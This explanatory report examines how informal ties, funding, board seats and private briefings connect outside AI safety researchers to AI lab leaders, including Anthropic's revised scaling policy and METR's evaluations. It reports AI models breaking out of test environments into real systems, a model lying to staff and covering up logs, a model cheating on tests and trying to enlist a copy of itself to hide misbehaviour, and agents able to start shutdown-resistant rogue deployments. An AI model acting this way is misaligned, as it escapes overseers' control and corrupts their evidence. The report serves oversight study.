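# Informal ties between outside safety researchers and AI lab leaders

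## What counts as an informal tie, and what counts as influence?

Some researchers who study the risks of advanced AI know the people who run the companies building it. Some are friends or relatives, some once worked together, and some have come to take each other seriously through long-running arguments. These relationships matter because the companies make many important decisions quickly and in private, and a researcher whom a chief executive trusts may influence those decisions without any contractual or legal right to do so.

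Suppose engineers at an AI company find on a Monday that its newest model has broken out of its test environment and into another firm's computers. The chief executive has until Thursday to decide whether to continue training, because a large block of rented computing time starts then. An outside researcher who has worked on this kind of failure for years has the chief executive's phone number. She might hear about the break-out that night, or read about it in a newspaper three weeks later. If she calls before Thursday, the chief executive might listen and continue training anyway. Or the company might stop the training, perhaps because of her call and perhaps because its lawyers had already insisted on it.

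The example has been plausible since July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) mentions several cases in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic reached real systems during testing. One was a breach that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he "felt very viscerally".

A lab here is a company that develops frontier AI models, and its leaders are the executives and directors who can start, stop or release a model or change company policy. OpenAI makes ChatGPT. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab, makes the Gemini models. An outside safety researcher works on AI risk and is not employed by the lab in question, but may have been recently. Many such researchers work at METR, a non-profit that measures what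 AI systems can do without human help, or at Redwood Research, a non-profit that looks for ways to get useful work out of a model safely even if the model works against its overseers.

### Ties and rights

An informal tie is a personal relationship through which information or advice passes without a contract, a formal position or a legal right. The researcher in the example has such a tie with the chief executive, who has no obligation to her. If the calls go unanswered, she has nobody to complain to.

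Formal arrangements give outsiders rights or powers that informal ties don't. An evaluator whose contract promises two weeks with a model before release can cite that clause if the lab offers three days. A board member has a vote and, with enough other votes, can replace the chief executive. A legal power doesn't depend on the company's goodwill at all. Rob Wiblin, who interviews researchers for the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, once worked at Australia's Productivity Commission. He recalled that it could demand almost any document from any company in the country, though he never saw it use that power.

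One person can have several of these ties at once. A director may be an old friend of the chief executive, and an evaluator with a contract may have shared an office with half the lab's safety team. When the lab gives such a person access, the friendship and the contract could each explain it.

Alumni networks and private briefings are also ties, though looser ones. An alumni network consists of a lab's former employees who stay in touch with one another and with current staff. In a private briefing, a lab gives non-public information to chosen outsiders, with or without a confidentiality agreement. Such an agreement is a contract, but it may bind only the outsider to keep the information secret, leaving the lab with no obligation to listen to the outsider's views.

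A tie also belongs to a person, not to the office that person holds. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) urges governments to consider measures such as placing independent auditors inside AI companies. Its co-authors include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, senior academics who work for neither lab. Pachocki and Clark signed in a personal capacity, according to a Greek news report, InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026). Hinton and Bengio therefore have a working connection to a senior figure at each lab, but neither lab has committed to anything the paper recommends.

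### What a tie can carry

Much of what passes through these ties is probably information leaving the labs. Ajeya Cotra, who led technical AI safety grantmaking at the funder Open Philanthropy in 2024, told 80,000 Hours that the safety scene in the San Francisco Bay Area had benefited from "close social ties" to lab staff, which gave it a sense of what might be coming. She also explained why labs would not simply publish such information. Labs attract imitators if they reveal that they are finding new techniques quickly, and they worry investors if the pace is slow. A lab would also be embarrassed to report that a model had lied to staff about something important and covered up the logs.

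Cotra doubted that rumours from San Francisco parties could change policy in Washington, London or Brussels. She thought public action with serious downsides needs official information that nobody has refuted. Her objection applies less to a private call to a lab's chief executive, who already has the facts and does not need the outsider to prove them.

Advice goes from the outside researcher to the lab leader. It may be a comment on a draft safety policy or an urgent plea to stop a training run. An outsider can give advice without inside information, but she then has to guess at the problem, and leaders can dismiss her for that reason alone.

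A tie may also bring physical or technical access, such as a desk in the building for a month or an account on an unreleased model. A lab that takes confidentiality seriously will want a written agreement for this kind of access, so the personal relationship is likely to matter earlier, when someone at the lab decides whom to ask.

Public endorsement mostly benefits the lab. When a respected critic says a company handled an incident well, regulators and job applicants may trust her word more than the company's. She has some bargaining power because she can withhold that praise. But a critic who hopes for another briefing has a reason to be gentle.

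A person can have one of these without the others. For example, a lab employee's flatmate may hear a lot about a model with problems but never speak to anyone who could stop it.

### From being told to changing the decision

Lab leaders may not hear an outsider's view of a problem she knows about, and if they do, they may not act on it. Political scientists who study lobbying have to make the same distinction. According to *Does Access Lead to Influence?*, a paper on interest groups in the European Union, scholars agree that access to policymakers and influence on their decisions are closely related but empirically separate, and the link between them may be spurious, meaning that some other factor produces both. For example, a chief executive who already leans towards caution is more likely to ring a cautious researcher and also more likely to halt the training, even if the call has no effect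 on that decision.

Dür (2008), in *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU*, adopts a definition that deals with this directly: influence is a causal relation between an actor's preferences about an outcome and the outcome itself. For an outside researcher, the equivalent is weight, the degree to which her view changed a decision that would otherwise have gone differently. To find out whether a tie carried weight in a particular case, one has to answer four questions:

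1. Did the outsider learn of the matter inside the decision window, that is, between leaders learning of a problem and committing to a course of action?
2. Did the leaders hear the outsider's view before they committed?
3. Did the decision move the outsider's way?
4. Would it have moved that way anyway?

A tie shows weight only if the answer is yes to the first three and no to the fourth.

Influence can be partial or hard to see. Suppose the researcher asks for a six-month halt, the leaders had planned none, and the lab stops for two weeks. She had some influence, but the result was far from what she asked for. Dür also describes counteractive lobbying, in which one group works to cancel out another's efforts. If investors were pressing for an earlier release at the same time and the lab kept to its schedule, the researcher may have prevented the earlier release, even though the unchanged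 schedule makes it look as if she had no effect.

Some kinds of influence fall outside these questions. Dür points out that interest groups can shape a proposal while officials are still drafting it and then have no need to lobby at the end. Similarly, an outsider who helped write a lab's rules on pausing three years ago may affect what happens on Thursday without hearing of the incident. Decision-makers also take into account the reactions they expect. In Dür's example, the European Commission is likely to consider how farm lobbies will react before it proposes farm policy reform. A lab's leaders may likewise hold back a model because they can guess what outside evaluators would publish about it. These effects may be large, but they do not depend on anyone having direct contact with the chief executive.

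### Why public evidence rarely settles the matter

Dates and documents can often show whether an outsider knew in time, and comparing her published position with the lab's announcement shows whether the two agree. It is much harder to establish what would have happened without her. Dür describes Maria Green Cowles's well-known study of the role that the European Round Table of Industrialists, a business group, played in the passage of the Single European Act in the 1980s. Cowles pointed to the group's access to key decision-makers, the presence of its ideas in the decisions, and the timing of its activities, which coincided with the relaunch of European integration. This is good evidence that officials heard the group and that the outcome matched what it wanted, but whether the outcome would have been the same without the group is still a matter of judgement.

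There is usually less evidence with labs, because a private call that works leaves few traces. The lab might announce a delay and give technical reasons, and neither party has much reason to mention the call. Dür warns that a researcher who reconstructs a decision step by step may find no trace of lobbying behind closed doors and wrongly conclude that it had no effect. Ignoring the steps and comparing the outcome with what each party wanted can detect hidden influence, but it also credits people with results that someone else produced. Dür thinks the step-by-step method is likely to understate influence and the comparison is likely to overstate it, so it helps to use both.

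Participants' own accounts of influence are not fully reliable. Dür notes that lobby groups sometimes exaggerate their influence to impress their members and sometimes play it down so that opponents do not organise against them. The officials they lobby tend to deny being influenced by anyone. People also misremember, because they connect unrelated events into a story afterwards.

Outside safety researchers have reasons both to claim influence over a lab and to keep quiet about it. A researcher who depends on donors has a reason to suggest that a lab listened to her. But she may also have promised confidentiality, want the lab to call again, or want to avoid a reputation for backroom power. *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*, a personal post by an OpenAI employee, classes attempts to gain influence within governments and corporations as "structural power-seeking", a label that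 does not imply bad intentions. The post adds, however, that an outside observer can hardly tell how far to trust the stated motives. Lab leaders have mixed incentives too, since they may want the public to know that they consulted independent experts and investors to know that they made up their own minds.

Some claims about private conversations cannot be checked. *Researchers United?*, a Brookings essay by a venture capitalist, argues that power over AI may rest more with the labs' technical staff than with their chief executives, because so few people can do the work. One technologist had told the writer that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model, a number that has since grown. The essay also says that lab executives agree about the power of their staff "in private conversations". They may well agree, but the essay doesn't name the executives or say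 when the conversations took place.

The point about staff matters for the fourth question because pressure from staff is another possible explanation whenever a lab becomes more cautious. Leaders who fear losing scarce engineers may give in to them, and would have done so even if no outsider had called.

The known cases are also a biased sample. Dür observes that case studies of lobbying tend to cover the most contentious decisions, since those get the most public attention. Public fights at labs produce leaks and lawsuits, whereas a conversation that ended in quiet agreement may leave no record. A short list of proven successes is therefore weaker evidence than it looks that informal ties fail to produce influence. It isn't evidence that they succeed either, because quiet failures are just as hard to see.

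### Fast takeoff and the decision window

A fast takeoff is a rise from roughly human-level to far superhuman AI within weeks or months. The usual explanation is a feedback loop in which AI systems take over the research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research faster. Chan and colleagues discuss how quick this could become using a quantity, r, that compares the growth in AI research labour with the diminishing returns that set in as easy discoveries run out. Progress accelerates when r is above 1, and they cite estimates between 1.2 and 1.9. If r stayed in that range after full automation of AI research, and no other bottleneck appeared, progress would reach ten times its present pace within about a year and a half.

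At that speed, the three days between Monday and Thursday in the example would cover about a month of progress at today's pace. A chief executive would have about seven hours to decide before the technology moved as far as it now does in three days. Chan and colleagues also expect an "unprecedentedly rapid series of decisions" about training and deploying new systems. They add that labs could automate much of their research without anyone outside seeing it, which would make it harder for an outsider to learn of a problem in time. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) lists "deliberation at the company" among the things that AI capabilities may outpace once AI systems help to improve themselves.

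None of this is certain. Chan and colleagues say that a shortage of computing power for experiments, or tasks that resist automation, could slow the loop, but that there is little evidence on either. Ord argues that the most explosive kind of growth is harder to reach than recent models suggest, because the time each loop takes would have to shrink rapidly towards zero. Training runs for frontier models can currently take three months or more. If that lasted, leaders would still have some time to think between generations, unless they found ways to keep improving a model after its main training run.

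## Who is tied to whom, and how did the ties form?

For most of the 2010s only a few people worked on the risks of advanced AI, and many of them lived in or near San Francisco. They funded and hired one another, and some shared houses. Many of the ties between outside safety researchers and today's lab leaders date from those years.

### Funding

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has funded much of the research on AI risk, recommended a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a non-profit. According to its *OpenAI General Support* (2017), the foundation expected the money itself to do some good, but the case for the grant depended on the partnership that came with it. Holden Karnofsky, the foundation's executive director, would join OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversee its safety and governance work. He planned to visit about once a week and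 expected to argue for research on alignment, which tries to make AI systems act in line with human values, and for close study of the policy problems AI might bring.

OpenAI had first approached Open Philanthropy for money for safety research, and the foundation responded with a larger proposal. The two organisations already had close personal ties. Two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to the foundation and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed these ties and counted the informal relationships as an advantage because they would help the organisations communicate. It had also judged that OpenAI and DeepMind best fitted its criteria, largely on the views of its technical advisers. It didn't specify which advisers, but at least two of its technical advisers worked at OpenAI,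 which received the money.

The board seat turned Karnofsky's personal tie into a formal position with a vote. Helen Toner also had a vote when she sat on the same board during the crisis of November 2023. If Karnofsky made OpenAI more careful in those years, his vote, the money and the friendships are all possible explanations.

Outsiders know about the shared house partly because Open Philanthropy made the grant before August 2017. Under its *Relationship Disclosure Policy*, the foundation has generally not published such relationships since then, and it has removed most of the older disclosures from its website. It said that some had intruded unnecessarily on the privacy of staff and grantees. Later grants may involve similar ties that have not been made public.

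Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, invested in AI companies because he thought the technology was dangerous and hoped to steer it. He wanted to "displace money that doesn't care", he said in Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups* (2023). He had been reading the essays of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an early AI safety organisation, and a four-hour conversation with Yudkowsky in 2009 ended his doubts. Through MIRI he met Dario Amodei. Tallinn became an early backer and board member of DeepMind, and his fund ended up with about 1% of the company. He also met regularly with Amodei and others at OpenAI but never invested in it. When Tallinn heard that Amodei was leaving to start a company, he got in touch at once, and he later led Anthropic's first large funding round, worth $124 million.

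Tallinn didn't take a seat on Anthropic's board. In April 2026 he told Steve Hsu, a physicist who hosts the podcast *Manifold*, that a seat would have been a conflict of interest and would have interfered with his work at the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit he co-founded. He argued for Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of MIRI who worked at Open Philanthropy, to take the seat instead.

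Tallinn has said openly that his money bought him little influence. He told Semafor in 2023 that "Plan A failed," after Anthropic and other labs he had funded declined to sign the Future of Life Institute's open letter calling for a six-month pause. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, said the company's policy is not to sign petitions. Three years later, Anthropic delayed the release of a very capable model, Claude Mythos, and Hsu asked Tallinn whether he had played a part. Tallinn answered "not directly". He said that Anthropic's board had grown, so each stakeholder had less of a voice, and that events moved so fast that he found them hard to follow when he wasn't in town. He doesn't think he can make a company do something it doesn't want to do.

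Tallinn might be understating his influence, but his account fits the record on the pause letter. His money was probably also easy to replace, which would have given Anthropic little reason to defer to him. He has argued that the company could have raised a similar sum from ordinary venture capital firms.

### Former colleagues

In 2021 a group of OpenAI staff that included both Amodeis founded Anthropic. People familiar with the matter told Semafor that the group did so partly because it thought OpenAI was not focused enough on safety. The split also moved personal ties from one lab to the other. The Amodeis had connected Open Philanthropy to OpenAI four years earlier, and now they connected it to OpenAI's competitor. An outsider whose main contact at OpenAI had been Dario Amodei lost that access to the lab, even though its chief executive had not changed.

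Beth Barnes left OpenAI in the summer of 2022, after three years as a researcher there, and founded the organisation that became METR. She told TIME that she had been one of the company's most openly critical employees and expected to be more effective pushing for safety from outside. She also thought that a neutral third party should develop tests for dangerous capabilities. She started alone, inside the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that Christiano had founded after he left OpenAI. By the time her group became independent in December 2023, both OpenAI and Anthropic had worked with it on testing their models.

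Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes METR's staff as a mix of former lab researchers and people from the organisations that fund and recruit for AI safety. Lab employees may be quicker to answer an email from a former colleague. But METR also had scarce skills when TIME called it the only safety-testing organisation to have partnered with leading AI companies. Few other organisations could test whether a lab's models were able to copy themselves across the internet.

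Barnes's case also shows that a working relationship can survive open disagreement. Some former employees campaigned against their old employers, but she offered hers something it wanted.

### Family, friends and advisers

Karnofsky and Daniela Amodei later married, and she became Anthropic's president. He eventually left Open Philanthropy to study AI risk at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. In *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*, he explained that he left because he was no longer much involved in grantmaking. For a time, a full-time analyst of AI risk was married to the president of a frontier lab. Few ties could be closer, but its effects are hard for outsiders to see because what a couple say to each other at home is private.

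Friendships are less binding, but they can last a long time. Tallinn has known Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, since about 2011. Tallinn told Hsu that he has fairly good relationships with the leaders of all the top AI companies and doesn't find it hard to be friendly with people whose work alarms him.

Some ties come with a title. When Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, launched in 2023, it named Dan Hendrycks, who directs the non-profit Center for AI Safety, as an adviser. An adviser has a recognised reason to call a company's leaders, which a friend may not have. But the leaders don't have to take the advice, and the title doesn't show how often they ask for it.

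### Dense and thin connections

Anthropic probably has the most ties to outside safety researchers. Its founders came from the same small circle as those researchers, its early investors included people worried about AI risk, and it has hired from the foundation that funds much of the field. OpenAI had comparable ties in 2017 but lost many of them when Anthropic's founders left.

At Google DeepMind, outside safety researchers have ties to the lab's own safety researchers and to Hassabis, but they may not have ties to the people above him. Tallinn guessed that Hassabis spends much of his effort on Google's internal politics, so a friend who persuaded him might still have persuaded only one of the people involved in the decision.

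Weak ties are harder to document because people rarely record whom they don't know. Tallinn named Yann LeCun, for years Meta's chief AI scientist, as someone who dismisses the risk of losing control of AI. He thinks such leaders struggle to recruit, and he took the huge sums Mark Zuckerberg spent on hiring for Meta as some evidence of this. If he is right, researchers who worry about the risk tend to work elsewhere, and Meta has fewer former employees who could later raise it with an old boss. At xAI, the obvious link is Hendrycks, an adviser, and that tie could disappear if he resigned.

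Tallinn also said he had little visibility into China. Hsu had just visited leading AI researchers in Beijing and Shenzhen, and found them less convinced than their American counterparts that human-level AI is close. Both men thought the Chinese government mattered more than the companies. An outsider's good friend at a Chinese lab might therefore be unable to make the decision.

Researchers tend to befriend leaders who already take the risk seriously, so the ties may be strongest at the labs that need the least persuading. The lab that is ahead may also be one where outsiders know hardly anyone, so they might learn of a dangerous result there from a newspaper. Their influence at other labs would be a poor substitute. Tallinn argued that a company that slows down alone drops out of the race while the others carry on. If a trusted researcher persuaded Anthropic to pause while a Chinese developer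 was ahead, the pause would not slow that developer.

Tallinn thinks that staff and ideas move between the American labs so freely that none is far behind the others. If so, a researcher with good contacts at the second-placed lab can probably guess what the leading lab can do, even though she has no contact there to call.

### How ties end

Many ties weaken without a quarrel. Tallinn described his relations with the heads of the top labs as good, but when he talked to Hsu, he hadn't spoken to Sam Altman for about two years and said he had little idea what was going on at OpenAI. Christiano left OpenAI for his own non-profit, then became head of safety at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body. He may still know the same people, but he now deals with the labs as an official.

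Labs also hire the outsiders who know them best. Joe Carlsmith, who had worked at Open Philanthropy since 2019, joined Anthropic in late 2025 to help design the character of its Claude models. Karnofsky also joined Anthropic after his time at Carnegie. People who make this move may gain influence, because they can attend meetings and see unreleased models. But they are no longer independent of that lab, since they have a manager there and usually a financial stake, and its leaders have one fewer independent outsider whom they trust.

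### The case for a seat at the table

Open Philanthropy set out the main argument for close ties with AI labs in 2017. Only a few organisations seemed likely to build transformative AI, and events more than ten years away were very hard to plan for. A funder that worked closely with one of those organisations could respond to whatever happened, whereas a grant for a particular line of research would be useful only if that research turned out to matter. Open Philanthropy thought that if transformative AI came within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over the outcome than groups that worked only on reducing risk. Even a small chance of affecting OpenAI's conduct could then be worth $30 million.

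The foundation expected other benefits, such as better relationships with top researchers and more respect for safety work within the field. When it reviewed the partnership, it planned to ask whether its involvement had made a concrete difference to what OpenAI did.

People inside the labs make a similar argument. In the comments on *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*, a safety researcher at DeepMind said that a good part of his work went into making alignment look legitimate, and defended this as worthwhile. Colleagues who come to believe a problem is real may later listen when someone tells them it has arrived.

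Oliver Habryka attacked a more ambitious version of the plan when he closed the shared office he ran in Berkeley for people working on AI risk. Habryka and Pace's *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* (2023) reproduces his messages to the office's members. He thought Anthropic was building powerful models to have a "seat at the table when AI gets really dangerous", where it would behave better than its competitors. He wrote that this might work if Anthropic's leaders were trustworthy, but that otherwise the plan had only added another company to the race. He felt he could judge their character only slightly better than that of the people who ran FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that had collapsed in a fraud scandal a few months earlier.

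His objection also applies to outsiders. A researcher who lends a lab her reputation or gives it money helps it immediately, and in return she gets a chance of being heard later. Habryka believed that people worried about AI risk had played a substantial part in founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and that this had probably brought dangerous AI closer. He admitted he was unsure, and other money and talent might have produced similar labs anyway. But if he is right, the ties did harm years before they brought any benefit.

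### Insularity, conflicts of interest and power

Transformer reports that almost any AI safety researcher in the San Francisco Bay Area has close friends, colleagues or lovers at a frontier lab or in their own office. The article argues that people in such a small community may mistake agreement for truth. It quotes Hendrycks calling the enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability (working out what happens inside a neural network) "misguided" and blaming it on the tastes of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. If he is right, influence ran from the lab to outside researchers. Transformer is itself close to the people it criticises, since its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy.

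Habryka gave more direct evidence. Several researchers had told him they thought more clearly after getting away from Berkeley. Influential people had also asked him to delete posts from LessWrong, the online forum he runs, including some that said OpenAI did not take alignment seriously. He suspected they were worried about reputations. This is one person's account, and he was angry with the community at the time. Still, it describes a real danger for the outsiders in this report's opening example, who may discourage others from criticising a lab if they need its goodwill.

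The usual defense of these ties is that they save time. Alex Altair, an independent researcher, told Transformer that recruiting someone he knows is much easier than vetting a stranger. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the safety non-profit Apollo Research, said that even the fastest academic conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is a very long time in frontier AI. Speed is a good reason to consult a friend on an urgent decision, but a weaker reason to let the same friends settle what the field should study for the next five years.

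The conflicts of interest are easier to identify. In 2017 Karnofsky's foundation gave money to a lab that employed his future brother-in-law. Carlsmith will help shape Claude while holding Anthropic shares, and he acknowledges in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025) that this could distort his incentives. He plans to manage his finances so that he could comfortably leave the company or see the shares lose value. A commenter replied that anyone who might have to judge a model unsafe should not stand to lose a fortune by saying so. Carlsmith's plan would make such a loss bearable but would not prevent it.

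Open Philanthropy requires the staff who investigate grants to disclose relatives, partners, close friends, mentors and former employers where these overlap with their grantmaking. Its lawyers then list the conflicts that call for action. This may well prevent bad grants, but it can't reassure outsiders much because the foundation no longer publishes most of these relationships. Transformer's sources generally thought people handled such tensions in good faith, and the article's complaint was partly about appearances.

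Critics also see the ties as a quiet way to gain power. A rich foundation that gets a seat on a lab's board gains power whatever its motives, and people who distrust billionaires or closed circles have reason to object. Supporters can answer that nobody gets anything done without some power, and that the labs seek far more. Both points are fair, but the public still has no say in who advises a lab's leaders.

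Tallinn told Hsu that he tries to set good things in motion and does not coordinate matters behind the scenes. He now relies less on access to powerful people and works more on building public demand for AI rules, because his earlier efforts to shape regulation through legislators made little progress with the current US administration.

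## What do private briefings let outsiders learn and change?

A private briefing can be a remark from a friend at a party or a set of internal documents that an outsider reads under contract. Labs get nothing in return for gossip and often don't know about it. But when they share unreleased models and incident reports, they usually want some control over what the outsider can publish.

### Gossip and the insider's advantage

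Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research talks to lab staff very often, and he has tried to estimate how much he misses by not working at a lab. In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* (2026), he compares joining a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, where he would see what employees normally see, with staying outside but knowing now everything he would otherwise know n months later. His median guess was that the two would be equally useful for making AI go well if n were 2.5. The lab staff he asked gave a similar median answer, though he would like someone to do a proper survey.

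The answer depends on how much he already hears. Researchers he knows through AI safety usually tell him only what their employers would approve of, but others occasionally volunteer what seem to be important trade secrets. Some labs closely track rumours about their competitors, so he often gets good gossip about one lab from friends at another. A researcher without such friends would probably need a larger n.

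Shlegeris thinks safety work is the area where outsiders miss the most information. Lab staff know how their company trains a model to behave well, what tends to go wrong and how colleagues fix it. His main example is character training, which shapes a model's personality and values. Staff can also see how people at the company react to evidence that a model is misaligned, and whether they are likely to make good decisions under pressure. An outsider who might have to call a chief executive in a crisis would want to know this too. Some employees told Shlegeris that inside information had moderately changed their views on the risk of misalignment, while others said it had made little difference.

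Shlegeris thinks early knowledge of what models can do matters less than it used to. OpenAI finished the main training of GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, and it kept o1, its first reasoning model, secret for about ten months. Competition has since pushed labs to release models sooner. Even when Anthropic held back Claude Mythos, it published test results a month after staff began using the model. Shlegeris ranks secret training methods last, partly because open-weight models, which anyone can download, are not far behind the labs' own. Exceptions include the Chinchilla scaling laws, which describe how to divide computing power between a larger model and more training data. People at OpenAI and Anthropic knew these laws before DeepMind published them.

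Some comments on Shlegeris's post suggest that his estimate is too low. One reader pointed out that employees can run their own experiments, which teaches them more than reading about other people's. Another wrote that people inside labs work on ideas years before anyone knows they will succeed, and that secrets spread between labs much more than to the public. That commenter couldn't explain why open-weight models were so close behind at the time. Another doubted that they were, because developers of open-weight models may do less to keep test questions out of the training data. By contrast, one comment said that employees who believe their lab has the secret to some capability may ignore good research done elsewhere. Readers also disagreed about how secret character training is, since OpenAI and Anthropic have both published material on it.

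If a full-time job at a lab puts someone 2.5 months ahead of outsiders, an occasional briefing is probably worth less on average. But when a model breaks out of its test environment, one fact could matter more than months of ordinary news. Shlegeris also expects the employees' advantage to grow if AI speeds up AI research. A lab that was well ahead would have less reason to release its best models, and outsiders might hear less gossip. If progress were ten times as fast, a 2.5-month delay would put outsiders behind by about two years of progress at today's pace.

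### Early sight of Anthropic's safety policy

In 2023 Holden Karnofsky worked with METR to develop and promote the idea of a responsible scaling policy, in which a company sets out the safeguards it should have before its models reach a given level of capability. Anthropic adopted the first one that September. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, reports that eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks. Outsiders thus helped design the rules before any particular decision arose, which is one kind of influence that Dür describes in lobbying. Karnofsky was unusually close to Anthropic's leaders, and METR had expertise they needed, so it is hard to separate the effect of the personal tie from that of the idea's appeal.

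Karnofsky later helped remove the best-known part of the policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), he writes that he began advising Anthropic on its policy about a year after the company adopted it, joined full-time in January 2025 and started pushing for the change in February. Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026.

Anthropic had called the old policy a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. This implied that it would pause if the safeguards weren't ready. But a footnote allowed Anthropic to relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same capabilities without equivalent protection.

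Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) drops the general pledge, on the grounds that if a careful company paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that could automate or greatly speed up the work of top research teams. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. That promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such an argument and it can't yet match them. Neither promise applies in a close race with a careless competitor.

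Some outsiders saw the new policy before it came out. Karnofsky mentions "private feedback on previews" of the policy and related materials, but he doesn't name who gave it. He says many of them asked why Anthropic wasn't explaining the change differently, because they feared that one audience or another would get the wrong message. His post answers such questions at length, so the feedback may have shaped the explanation.

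Nothing public shows that the private review changed the policy. The reviewers could comment before Anthropic committed itself, and Karnofsky evidently heard them. But he published neither the drafts nor the comments, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone asked Anthropic to keep the pledge or whether some other clause changed in response. He had also been arguing for the new approach for about a year, and some reviewers may have agreed with him.

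The public reaction was mixed. Chris Painter of METR told TIME that he liked the emphasis on transparent risk reporting and on safety plans that outsiders could check. Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge in the wake of the Pentagon's pressure campaign* reported that he also feared a "frog-boiling" effect, in which one rationalisation follows another and the company never reaches a clear stopping point. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but then warmed to it. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and thought honesty about this was better than a promise it wouldn't keep.

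Oliver Habryka of LessWrong responded more angrily in the comments on Karnofsky's post. He wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company and that he should hold Anthropic to its thresholds. He had warned them that the planned protection against state-backed hackers was unachievable and that Anthropic would weaken the requirement before it took effect, but by his account almost all of them dismissed the warning. Version 3.0 of the policy then turned the most demanding security standard into a recommendation for the whole industry.

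Habryka predicted the outcome, but there's no sign that his warnings caused it. His close contact with staff may even have given him a less accurate picture of the pledge than a careful reading of the footnote would have. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher whose earlier comments Habryka quoted, replied that those comments correctly described when the policy required a pause and didn't address whether Anthropic might change it. Both men may be right about what was said. A friend at a lab can sincerely describe its current intentions but can't promise that the board will keep them.

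### Testing a model before its release

In June 2026 METR published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had given METR the final model and a "railfree" version, and let it read the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. OpenAI also answered questions about its risks and told METR about incidents inside the company, including some in which the model had tried to enlist another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

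This background information mattered because METR's main test gave no clear result. The test estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model can complete half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, for example by submitting code that exposed the hidden tests for a task. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted the cheating attempts as failures, more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes, and 71 hours (with a range from 13 to 11,400) if it left them out. METR did not consider any of these figures robust.

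METR still judged that the model was not far beyond the state of the art in software and research, and could not fully automate AI research. It based this judgement on the long-term trend in AI progress and on other test scores, which OpenAI supplied. METR learned more than it could have from the public version of the model, but it depended on OpenAI for part of the evidence. It is unclear whether METR's findings affected the decision to release the model.

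METR worked under a standard confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the published text. The two organisations informally understood that this review would check only for confidential information and intellectual property, and METR says it did not change its conclusions or tone as a result. METR could also freely publish anything that depended only on public information. But OpenAI could legally block conclusions about risk that drew on information it had shared privately, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

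In this case the contract favoured OpenAI, and METR's independence depended partly on trust. OpenAI seems to have kept to the understanding, but if it had refused to approve an alarming conclusion, METR would have had little recourse.

### Private reports at four companies

METR got more access for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. The companies also shared non-public information about what those models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was. METR wrote a private report for each company, then a public report after the companies decided which non-public details it could disclose.

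METR assessed the risk of a "rogue deployment", a group of AI agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but not to make it highly robust against attempts to shut it down. It expected this to change substantially within months. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains that some of the evidence came from incidents the companies had reported to METR privately. Someone relying on public documents would not have known about those incidents, and a friend at one lab could not have compared all four companies.

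The industry-wide assessment took METR months to arrange and complete. METR's *Progress Report* (2025), which covers September to November of that year, describes plans for it. METR then had to pitch the project to the companies and agree terms with them. The law firm Neal & Leroy (2026) advised it on structuring and negotiating the agreements. The assessment window opened on 16 February, about 11 weeks after the end of November, and closed four weeks later. METR published the report on 19 May, nine weeks after the window closed. These dates don't show exactly how long the pitching and negotiation took, but the whole process was far too slow to inform a decision due within days.

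In an important concession to METR, the companies had no right to approve the public report. They received a courtesy draft a week before planned publication, and METR made only minor edits and additions in response. But each company could redact or anonymise its own non-public information. METR promised to point out a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It admits that this was a subjective judgment and that companies removed some interesting supporting details without any note in the text.

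Until it had approved the use of its information, each company could also withdraw without a public announcement. Readers of the report therefore can't tell whether a fifth company took part and then left.

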